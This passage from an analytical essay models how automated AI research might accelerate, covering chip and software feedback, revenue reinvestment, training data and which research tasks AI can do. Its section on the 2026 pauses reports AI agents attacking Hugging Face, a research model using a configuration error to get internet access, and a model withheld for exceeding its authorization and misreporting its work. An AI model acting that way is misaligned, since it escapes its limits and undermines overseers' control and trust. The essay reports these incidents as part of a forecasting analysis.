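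*GATE* does distinguish how quickly the two kinds of gain spread. Better software improves every chip a company already owns, whereas better hardware helps only through the chips it buys from then on. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and spends just enough to replace the roughly 30% that *GATE* assumes wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If software doubles in quality, effective compute rises to 200 at once. If new chips instead offer twice as much compute per dollar and spending stays the same, the company's stock reaches only about 126 units after a year and takes 2.3 years to make half of its eventual gain.

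What the multiplication leaves out is the match between chip and program. The following speeds are illustrative.

| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| New program | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The new chip alone increases speed by 30%, and the new program alone increases it by 10%. A model that multiplies these gains predicts 1.43 times the original speed, but together they reach 2.6 times. An analyst who tests both chips with the old program will credit hardware with a factor of 1.3 and software with the remaining factor of 2. But if the company could not have replaced its chips, the new program would have increased speed by only 10%.

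An estimate of r from years when chips kept improving can therefore be too high for a world in which they don't. If a fifth of the software progress (on a logarithmic scale) behind the OpenAI estimate of 0.96 depended on new chips, r at fixed hardware would be about 0.77. Nobody has measured the true share. The error can also make returns to chip research look too high, because someone who tests both programs on the old chip will credit software with 1.1 and hardware with nearly 2.4.

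How much this error matters also depends on the measure of progress. A better attention program hardly changes the number of arithmetic operations, so counting operations mostly misses its benefit. Operation counts do include the savings from a mixture of experts, even though a company with slow links between its chips couldn't turn all of those savings into speed. Measures based on training time or cost include both effects, so they are more prone to this error.

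### Chips built for older algorithms

Engineers must finalise a chip's design well before it reaches a data centre, and they optimise it for the algorithms they know. Today's AI chips devote much of their capacity to matrix multiplication. Suppose researchers discover a method that needs a fifth as many operations as current methods, but existing chips run those operations at a quarter of the usual speed. The new method would be only 1.25 times as fast as current methods on existing chips, but might be five times as fast on chips designed for it.

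Historical data already reflect part of this problem, because researchers have always used chips that others designed earlier. But a new generation of chips used to arrive every few years and could make a promising method practical. In a software intelligence explosion, methods could change a great deal while the chips stayed the same. Only this growing mismatch requires a correction, which lowers the feedback strength.

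AI researchers could respond by looking for methods that suit the chips they have. This is a good task for automation, because a computer can check within minutes whether a new routine is correct and how fast it runs. But such routines can only be made slightly more efficient, so continued progress would have to come from algorithms that need less computation, and the fixed chips would run some of these more efficiently than others.

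### Sectors that improve each other

A software-only model also leaves out AI's contribution to chip design. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it by treating the economy as a network of research sectors. In the model, progress in one sector, or automation of its research, makes research in the others more productive.

The network can be written as a matrix, M. The entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which discovery in sector i speeds up when the technology of sector j improves by 1%. Here is an illustrative matrix for software and chips:

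| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of software discovery | +0.8% | +0.4% |
| Rate of chip discovery | +0.3% | +0.7% |

If chips stay fixed, only the 0.8 for software matters. It is below 1, so progress slows, and each doubling of software quality takes about 15% longer than the one before. If software stays fixed, progress in chips also slows, because the 0.7 for chips is below 1 too.

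If both improve, software by 4% and chips by 3%, the rate of software discovery rises by 0.8 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.4%, and the rate of chip discovery by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3%. Each increase is 1.1 times the improvement in that technology, so both growth rates rise.

The factor of 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is a number μ for which some combination of improvements passes through the matrix with its proportions unchanged, multiplied by μ. For this matrix, the eigenvalues solve

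(0.8 − μ)(0.7 − μ) − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0

and are 1.1 and 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on the network model, state its condition as a dominant eigenvalue above 1. In the example, neither sector can sustain acceleration alone, but together they can.

The acceleration is slow, however. The two growth rates rise in proportion if chips improve five-sevenths as fast as software. In that case, if software quality doubles in the first year, each later doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before, and it takes more than 15 years for progress to become ten times as fast.

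The condition becomes simpler if the same AI workforce does both kinds of research and its size is proportional to A × H, because better software and better chips both allow more AI researchers. Applying the law of motion to each sector, and assuming that neither accelerates alone, the eigenvalue condition reduces to

(1 − r_A)(1 − r_H) < r_A × r_H

which is the same as r_A + r_H > 1. The example fits this pattern. With λ at 0.4 for software and 0.3 for chips, and β at 0.6 for both, r is 0.67 for software and 0.5 for chips. The sum is 1.17.

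### Five percent automation elsewhere

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. It also includes economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research.

A rough calculation shows how so little automation could matter. Suppose that automating a share of research tasks multiplies a sector's r by that share. Take the r of 0.96 for software, which is just too low for acceleration, and an r of 4 for chip technology, a figure that Forethought considers plausible. Full automation of software research and 5% automation of chip research give

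0.96 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.16

which is above the threshold. These are not the paper's parameters, but they illustrate its main point. If software is close to the threshold by itself, a small contribution from a sector with high returns is enough.

If software is far below the threshold, that contribution doesn't help much. When experimental compute is scarce, software's r could be as low as 0.32, and the sum would be only 0.52. Better chips would also allow more experiments, but with the labour and compute weights from the OpenAI estimate, this wouldn't change the answer. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In the calculation above, chip research would have to become much more than 5% automated.

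### Three loops and their odds

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the feedback into three loops. In a companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson and others estimate how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration once AI has fully automated the work in it.

| Loop | What AI does | Estimated r | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone |
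|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and other non-hardware methods | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of chip companies and their suppliers | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds chips and factories, using robots | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |

Forethought's estimate for chip technology starts with historical data that suggest an r of about 5 for all research inputs together. Forethought assumes human thought makes up 60% of those inputs, which lowers r to 3. It then roughly doubles the figure because better chips allow companies to train more capable AI researchers and run more of them. Because the easiest improvements come first, it reduces the result to about 4. It lowers the estimate again, without giving a new number, because many experts think current chip technology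 is approaching fundamental limits.

The historical figure of 5 supports the claim that chip research has had high returns, though it may include gains from designing chips and software together, which are partly due to software. The later adjustments are judgements, and the doubling for capability depends on the value of a more capable researcher, which is unmeasured.

If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in robot technology raises r above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for such scarcity.

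Forethought combines the loops by adding their r values, as in the two-sector example. It estimates the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. If the separate probabilities were independent, the chance that at least one loop could sustain acceleration alone would already be about 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Forethought's lower figures make sense because the loops share some possible weaknesses. For example, all three will be weaker if more intelligence turns out to help research little.

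Forethought calls the note rough, and the note's probabilities don't account for regulation or any other human decision to slow down. They also concern whether progress would accelerate at all, not whether there would be a fast intelligence explosion.

### Waiting for chips

The loops that pass through hardware are probably stronger than the software loop, but slower. *GATE* cites an estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. An existing factory can make a new chip, but engineers still have to design and test the chip and wait for it to be manufactured, and the company has to install enough of them to make a difference. In *GATE*, the cost of new compute also rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, because chip makers depend on specialised equipment and materials that are hard to scale up.

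Burtsev's limit on amplification is ln(N)/τ a year, where N is the strength of the feedback and τ is its delay in years. Roughly compared, the limit is 0.66 a year for software, with an N of 1.39 and a half-year delay, and 0.46 for chip technology, with an N of 4 and an assumed three-year delay. A tenfold acceleration would take at least three and a half years through software and at least five through chips, even though the chip feedback is nearly three times as strong. If the chip delay were two years, the two limits would be about equal.

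The delay also changes the order of events in the two-sector example. Suppose software quality initially takes 4.5 months to double, and the first chips that AI helped design arrive after three years. Until then, only the 0.8 in the matrix applies, and progress slows to roughly half its initial pace. Someone looking at the data in the third year might conclude that the feedback was too weak to sustain acceleration, just before better chips began to strengthen it.

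Leaving out chip design therefore makes a 17-month forecast only slightly less accurate, but it can reverse the conclusion of a ten-year one. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues falls between these cases, at six years. With a three-year delay, that would allow about two rounds of chip improvement, whereas a singularity needs infinitely many in Ord's analysis. The simulation is better evidence that combined loops can cross the threshold than that they would do so on a particular date.

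## How deployment feeds and limits research

Better chips help a company only if it can pay for them. AI companies get that money from customers, or from investors who expect customers later, and software-only models leave out both sources. Companies sell the same AI systems they use for research, so deployment (putting a trained model to work, for customers or inside the company) both helps and hinders research.

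| Link | What a forecast gets wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Sales and investment pay for chips | Feedback too weak, once new chips have had time to arrive |
| Users supply data and reveal failures | Feedback too weak over years, but too strong over months |
| Customers use chips that research could use | Too much compute for research |
| A model helps research only after the company deploys it internally | Progress too fast |

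### Money from customers and investors

A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for chips to train models and run experiments and AI researchers. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a Substack essay, argues that AI companies can rely on investors' money for a while, but that real-world use eventually has to justify the cost of training.

So far, investors pay for much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, but they note that the companies' budgets still depend mostly on investors' expectations. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, after postponing its stock market listing until the following year. Anthropic was days away from its own listing.

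Investment based on expected revenue can arrive before the revenue does, which speeds up the loop. It can also stop while models are still improving. The essay quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says he can't buy $1 trillion of compute a year in 2027 because the company would go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. Companies can therefore spend on compute ahead of revenue, but not as far ahead as the fastest forecasts of AI progress would justify.

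### A condition that includes money

Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition for self-sustaining acceleration to a company or economy that reinvests what AI earns. Software, data and the several kinds of compute now all accumulate, and the eigenvalue condition from the chip example reduces to a sum. With single letters in place of the paper's longer notation, it is

F + b(t + d) + r·w·a·b > 1

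F is the feedback strength without any money in the model, and r is the return to research. The other letters are elasticities:

- b is the percentage rise in the budget when models become 1% more capable.
- t, d and a are the percentage rises in capability from 1% more training compute, 1% more data and 1% better software.
- w is the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more research compute, both for experiments and for running AI researchers.

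F covers the software loop from the earlier sections. If capability had no effect on the budget, b would be zero and only F would remain.

The term b(t + d) describes a loop that needs no algorithmic progress. A more capable model earns more, the company spends the money on a larger training run or more data, and the next model is more capable still. If b(t + d) were above 1, this loop could sustain acceleration by itself, and software progress would speed up as a by-product because more capable AI does better research. The three-term condition assumes that the loop is weaker than that.

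The last term, r·w·a·b, describes a feedback loop that involves both money and research. Better software makes the AI more capable, which increases revenue. The company uses that revenue to buy more chips for running experiments and AI researchers, which lead to better software.

Cunningham and colleagues put no numbers into this condition, since several of the elasticities are unknown. A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Measure capability by effective compute (software quality times training compute), so that a and t are both 1, and ignore data. If AI does all the research, research effort comes entirely from compute, so w is also 1. On fixed chips, the OpenAI figures gave an r of 0.96 and a feedback strength, F, of 0.32. The condition becomes

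0.32 + b + 0.96b > 1

and b has to exceed about 0.35. While revenue tripled each year, training compute grew four- to fivefold and software efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grew 12- to 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that makes b about 0.4. A feedback loop that is far too weak on fixed chips ends up slightly above the threshold, at about 1.1, once the company can reinvest its revenue.

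This result depends on a correlation. Revenue also grows because customers learn to use existing models and AI companies hire more sales staff, so the true b may well be lower than 0.4. Revenue could also rise without better models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than the companies earn from them, which leaves room to charge more.

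### One for one

The condition also assumes that new compute and data grow in proportion to output, so that a company whose budget rises by 10% adds chips and data 10% faster.

One-for-one growth seems too generous an assumption for chips, because faster expansion costs disproportionately more. If the cost rose with the square of the speed, a milder assumption than *GATE*'s, twice the spending would expand compute only 1.41 times as fast. Both terms that contain b would be half as large, and b would have to exceed 0.69. Money also can't buy everything else a data centre needs. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to reporting by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. One-for-one growth is doubtful for data too, because twice as many customers with similar questions don't supply twice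 as much useful information.

The value of b will also fall if AI companies become a large part of the economy. They can triple their revenue every year while that revenue is small compared with total spending, but eventually AI has to raise total output. There is little sign of that yet. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If effective compute grew 12-fold in each of those years, b for the whole economy would be about 0.001. The executives could be badly wrong, but the loop through a single company's revenue is currently far stronger than the loop through GDP.

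### Chips that serve customers

Revenue from customers helps AI companies buy chips, but serving those customers also uses chips. Outsiders have no good measure of how much compute this takes from research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data even on what companies spend on running models for their own research.

Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million AI researchers depends on how OpenAI divides its tokens between research and sales. If all 10^13 tokens a day went to research, none would be left to sell. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) lists the price of OpenAI's cheaper new model as $5 per million output tokens. At that price, 10^13 tokens a day would bring in about $18 billion a year, more than a third of the $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. The true figure could be quite different, because flagship models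 cost more, input tokens cost less, and no company sells everything its chips can produce. A company with patient investors might still give up those sales for a few months if it thought AI researchers were worth more than customers, but it would then have less revenue to pay for the next generation of chips.

Better software can also free up chips for research by reducing the compute needed to serve customers. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses half to serve customers and half for research. If its software becomes twice as efficient and customers' usage stays the same, serving them takes only 25 units, and research compute rises from 50 to 75. If customers respond by doubling their usage, research compute stays at 50.

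Terra costs half as much as its predecessor, and OpenAI says that on one benchmark of professional tasks it matches the larger GPT-6 Astra at a tenth of the price per token. Price cuts on this scale usually increase use, so research may not end up with more chips. Even if serving customers took no compute, research compute in the example could only double, so more efficient serving can boost research temporarily but can't sustain acceleration.

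### How much software progress is data progress

Forecasters usually calculate software quality as the improvement left after accounting for compute. That remainder includes better training data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for a large part of algorithmic progress. His main example is a pair of open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3. By his account, their architectures and training setups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better, almost entirely because its training data is larger and much closer to the tasks that people care about and test. Companies now pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they build copies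 of popular websites where AI agents can practise. Millidge puts the revenue of two data suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. He admits that he offers little hard evidence, and he suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute each time.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small experiment of this kind. The experiment combined model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025 and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains. But the gains overlap considerably. Multiplied together, they would make training 44 times as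 efficient, but the newest design with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, an improvement of 1.57 times a year over six years.

These results might not hold for frontier models. Small models have little capacity and benefit greatly from carefully chosen text, whereas large ones may learn more from a bigger, messier collection. Many improvements in model design matter mainly because they make large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, the source of many recent gains.

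The consequences for r depend on where the data comes from. Most of the data sets in the experiment are selections from the same scrapes of the web, and selecting text is research that AI could do on a fixed stock of chips. The article credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that automated researchers could test different selections and see which works best. An r that includes these gains is a fair guide until the good text runs out. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, but that the supply of data for later stages of training might be easier to expand.

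Data from users and paid experts is different because it comes from outside the company. Nobody has measured how much of the progress behind the estimate of r = 0.96 came from this data, but if it was a third and the supply stopped, r would fall to 0.64. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument from earlier work that a data shortage needn't become a bottleneck if most algorithmic progress makes each piece of data go further.

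Even if customers keep supplying data, a software-only forecast has a problem, because faster progress leaves less time to collect data for each advance. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. Unless far more people use the models, each doubling of software quality would have about a tenth as much user data behind it as it does today.

### Data as a by-product of work

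Over longer periods, using AI adds to the supply of data. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy of many tasks, each assigned to people or machines depending on which can do it more cheaply. Doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it. This is true even when people do the task, so their work helps machines replace them.

Machines may not take over every task. Suppose that 1% more data makes them 0.5% more productive at a task. If a 1% fall in a task's cost raises demand for it by less than 2%, tasks with little data catch up, and machines eventually do almost everything. If demand rises by more than 2%, capital can concentrate on the tasks that already have the most data, and people keep the rest. But if some data is useful for several tasks, and a chain of such overlaps connects all the tasks, automation becomes complete in the long run even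 when demand rises by more than 2%.

Full automation may take a very long time. Automation can be fast at first, but if the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks done by people falls only as a power of time. If that share were inversely proportional to time, for example, each halving would take twice as long as the one before.

If the economy can accumulate capital, however, growth becomes explosive within a finite time, even if extra data brings steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Old data in the model never loses its value, so machines keep getting more productive and taking over more tasks. A finite time can still be long, and some real data goes out of date, but the result suggests that leaving out data from deployment makes long-run feedback look too weak.

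Farboodi and colleagues show that, in the short run, a core of closely related tasks with plenty of data can be automated quickly while the rest of the economy lags behind. AI research could be part of such a core, since AI companies, as Chan and colleagues point out, have unmatched data on their own work.

### Where models can do without users

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, companies have found a way around both problems that doesn't require users. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks which attempts succeed, and the model learns from the results.

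AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the effect. Biology suits it less well. A model can propose thousands of drug molecules in an afternoon, but testing whether one works requires laboratory experiments and eventually patients, so the feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. Chan and colleagues regard it as an open question how far automatic checking will extend beyond mathematics and code.

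A shortage of user data might therefore do little harm to F and much more to b. AI could keep improving at research without customers, but the company's revenue also depends on medicine, law and other fields where it is harder to check an answer. (Whether skill at research carries over to such fields is part of the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities, which the next section takes up.)

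Users also discover failures that developers miss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company had its AI model, Claude, review past changes to its code. Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat service. The rest would presumably still have reached customers. AI reviewers will get better, but millions of users will probably keep running into situations that nobody thought to test.

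### Deployment inside the company

A new model can't help with research until the company's own staff and agents can use it. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so the software loop doesn't depend on a product launch. This weakens the case for including customers in a short-term forecast.

Internal use of AI already makes researchers much more productive. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

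Anything that delays internal use therefore lengthens each pass through the research loop. In Burtsev's model, reaching a tenfold acceleration with r at 1.39 takes at least seven passes, so an extra month of safety testing before each internal deployment would add at least seven months. If more capable models needed longer tests, the delay would grow as software improved, and acceleration would weaken.

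### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the development of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face by the company's own agents and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety.

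A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks without human help. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's rules then require safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. They also call for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore affected researchers' use of these models as well as the training of new ones. Frontier training now runs without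 internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences, which may have shortened the pause.

Also in late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the model had not met the company's safety standards. In the statement Bloomberg quotes, OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both faults would matter at least as much in an AI that does research with access to the company's own systems.

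The shelved release seems to have hurt OpenAI less than it might have. It released Terra in October, although Terra also meets the Critical threshold, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months after the cancellation. If OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model (the result of the main training run, before later refinement) and trained it further, it lost some flagship sales but wasted little of the compute it had already used. The $1.25 trillion valuation suggests investors had not lost interest.

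These events are good evidence that internal deployment can delay research, but they provide little evidence about the links through revenue and data. OpenAI stopped because of safety concerns and its own rules, and a less cautious company might have continued. The pauses were also short. Eleven days is about 8% of the 4.5 months that software quality currently takes to double. At ten times today's pace, though, a doubling would take about two weeks, and an 11-day pause during each doubling would nearly double that time. One company's experience over a few months can't show whether pauses will become longer, shorter or more frequent as models improve.

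### Months and years

Over a few months, leaving out deployment tends to make the feedback look too strong. Extra revenue has not yet turned into extra chips, so the terms containing b contribute almost nothing. Customers keep using some of the existing chips, user data arrives no faster than before, and each new model needs safety checks before researchers can use it. Over several years, leaving out deployment tends to make the feedback look too weak, because the company can buy chips and data with the revenue from its better models. In the rough calculation above, the total rises from 0.32 to about 1.1.

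A forecast of how much AI will improve may be too low, even over a short period, if it assumes a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate continued, capacity would grow more than fivefold during the 17 months of Chan and colleagues' extrapolation, which holds the stock of chips fixed. Most of that growth isn't feedback from the acceleration, because companies had already planned or ordered many of the chips, but researchers could still use them.

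When the error changes direction depends mainly on how long it takes for a better model to lead to more working chips. The delay could be about a year if investors pay in advance and chip makers have spare capacity. If the industry has to build new factories first, three years or more seems likelier. The error may never change direction if b is well below 0.35, or if chip supply responds weakly to spending. To narrow this down, Cunningham and colleagues want credible estimates of how an AI company's cost of raising money changes when its models improve.

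## Which research tasks AI can do, and how cheaply

Revenue and new chips let a company run more AI researchers, but extra AI researchers help only with work they can do. The law of motion leaves out this limit because it combines all research into a single quantity, R, so enough weak researchers always equal one strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If ability were a single number, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

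A growth model that measures AI research ability by counting copies, each treated as a complete researcher, can bias a forecast in either direction. If AI can't do some essential task, people have to do it, and running more copies speeds up only the rest of the work. The model then overstates the feedback from better AI to faster AI research. It understates that feedback when a new system is so capable that no number of older copies could match it.

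Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about 16% to 35% more copies of the weaker system, and that doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points. Doubling software quality (A) is therefore equivalent to having two to four times as many AI researchers (R). The usual assumption that R rises in proportion to A matches the bottom of that range. The range is very uncertain because it combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models, and it doesn't cover tasks that the weaker system can't do at all.

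Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up research in any field: the share of tasks it does, its productivity on those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. (He is not the Charles Jones behind the law of motion.)

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli puts these quantities into a model of AI research with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of compute yields on those tasks. These definitions differ slightly from ordinary usage. In this model, an AI system that writes better code at the same cost has become more efficient, and capability rises only when AI can do a task it couldn't do before. Quality and quantity are therefore still interchangeable within a task, which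 is more plausible for one task than for research as a whole.

Let L be the human researchers and X the AI labour that the chips supply, measured in researcher-equivalents. Research effort can't exceed either of two ceilings:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, here measures how easily output on one research task can replace output on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in *GATE*. The table applies the full formula, with research effort equal to 1 when people do all the tasks.

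| AI labour compared with human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, even the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could support would raise research effort less than sixfold. The human half of the work would take up nearly all the time. In the top row, by contrast, AI can do almost everything, but there is little AI labour, and a wider range of tasks only spreads it more thinly.

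A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Tadepalli defines a return for each, which is the number of times efficiency, or the human-imposed ceiling L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) in the case of capability, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1, and the lower return determines how strongly it accelerates.

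### Turning time horizons into a return

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the trend in AI's abilities from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it.

The conversion assumes that longer tasks are harder, and that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. It also assumes that, among long tasks, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k) (a Pareto tail). With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.31 for k, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people (1 − 2^(−1.31) ≈ 0.60).

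The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a logarithmic rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to training compute, which stays fixed in an explosion driven by software alone. With research labour growing at 0.86 a year, the capability return is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86)

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs, where 0.39 is 1 − σ. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The median across simulations is only 2.01, because the plausible ranges for k and σ extend further below the central values than above them.

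The estimate of k is based on only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. Including tasks as short as one hour lowers k to 0.52 and the capability return to about 1.4. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much of AI research lacks. If the hardest work for AI is hard because it is difficult to check, a longer time horizon may automate less research than calculated.

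### An efficiency return close to 1

For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. Half the weight goes to the cost of running open models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among language model training, image classification, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of gains that don't depend on scale. The weighted rate is 0.92 a year, so the efficiency return is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

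Data on the cost of running models would by themselves give a return of 1.36, whereas data on scale-independent gains would give only 0.10. Running costs are the right measure because they determine how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support, but the estimate covers few models and a short period.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges reflect only the spread of the published evidence. The finding that the efficiency return is the lower of the two is more robust, holding in 80% of draws.

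Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws where efficiency progress was in the fastest fifth and in none where it was in the slowest fifth.

These conditions describe the long run, but research effort could rise sharply before then. In the third row of the table, where AI labour is already 100 times human labour, research effort rises about twelvefold if AI goes from doing half the tasks to doing 90% of them, even with no gain in efficiency. A company with plenty of chips but few automatable tasks could therefore see progress accelerate for some time, even if the efficiency return is below 1. Some of the 37% of draws in which only efficiency falls short might look much like an explosion for a while.

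### The compute that Tadepalli leaves out

Tadepalli's model uses compute only to run AI researchers. It assumes that experiments never run short of compute and that there is no limit on what better methods can achieve without larger training runs. The 49% figure therefore applies only if research labour is the sole scarce input. Both assumptions make the feedback look too strong. If research effort includes compute, as in the OpenAI figures, it grows at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.80. If labour is also only a third of research effort and can't easily replace experiments, the feedback strength is about 0.27.

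Other simplifications could make the feedback look too weak. The model treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also assumes that people will always do some share of the tasks, however small. Tadepalli says that a different model would be needed if companies fully automate AI research within a few years, as some experts expect.

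### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI that can improve algorithms may not be able to do other valuable work. Cunningham and colleagues call the first ability narrow and the second broad. Only narrow capabilities are part of the feedback loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in medicine or law improves slowly.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each software improvement and whether that gain is shrinking. Suppose the feedback paths for software add up to 1.2, so software progress accelerates. If every 1% rise in software quality makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further software gains, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Their growth rate then falls by about 7% with each doubling of software quality. This could happen if progress outside AI research needs data that better algorithms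 can't supply.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division is too simple. A narrow acceleration would probably include mathematics and much of programming, where answers are easy to check. It could also lead to broader progress, for example if an AI system optimizing only for benchmark scores discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

If a forecast assumes a fixed supply of chips, modeling AI capability as a single quantity barely affects its estimate of software progress but overstates the effect on the economy. The simplification matters more over several years, because an acceleration limited to some capabilities would bring in less revenue to spend on chips than such a model would predict.

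### A spurt from one component

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of its own training than others. Suppose a training run needs two processes whose compute costs add up. Overall software quality, A, then depends on the quality of each process:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps improve only A₂. The share of the cost that goes to the second process is also the percentage by which A rises when A₂ rises by 1%. If that process starts with 90% of the cost, improvement has these effects:

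| Improvement in A₂ | Improvement in A | Second process's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 90% |
| 2 times | 1.8 | 82% |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0% |

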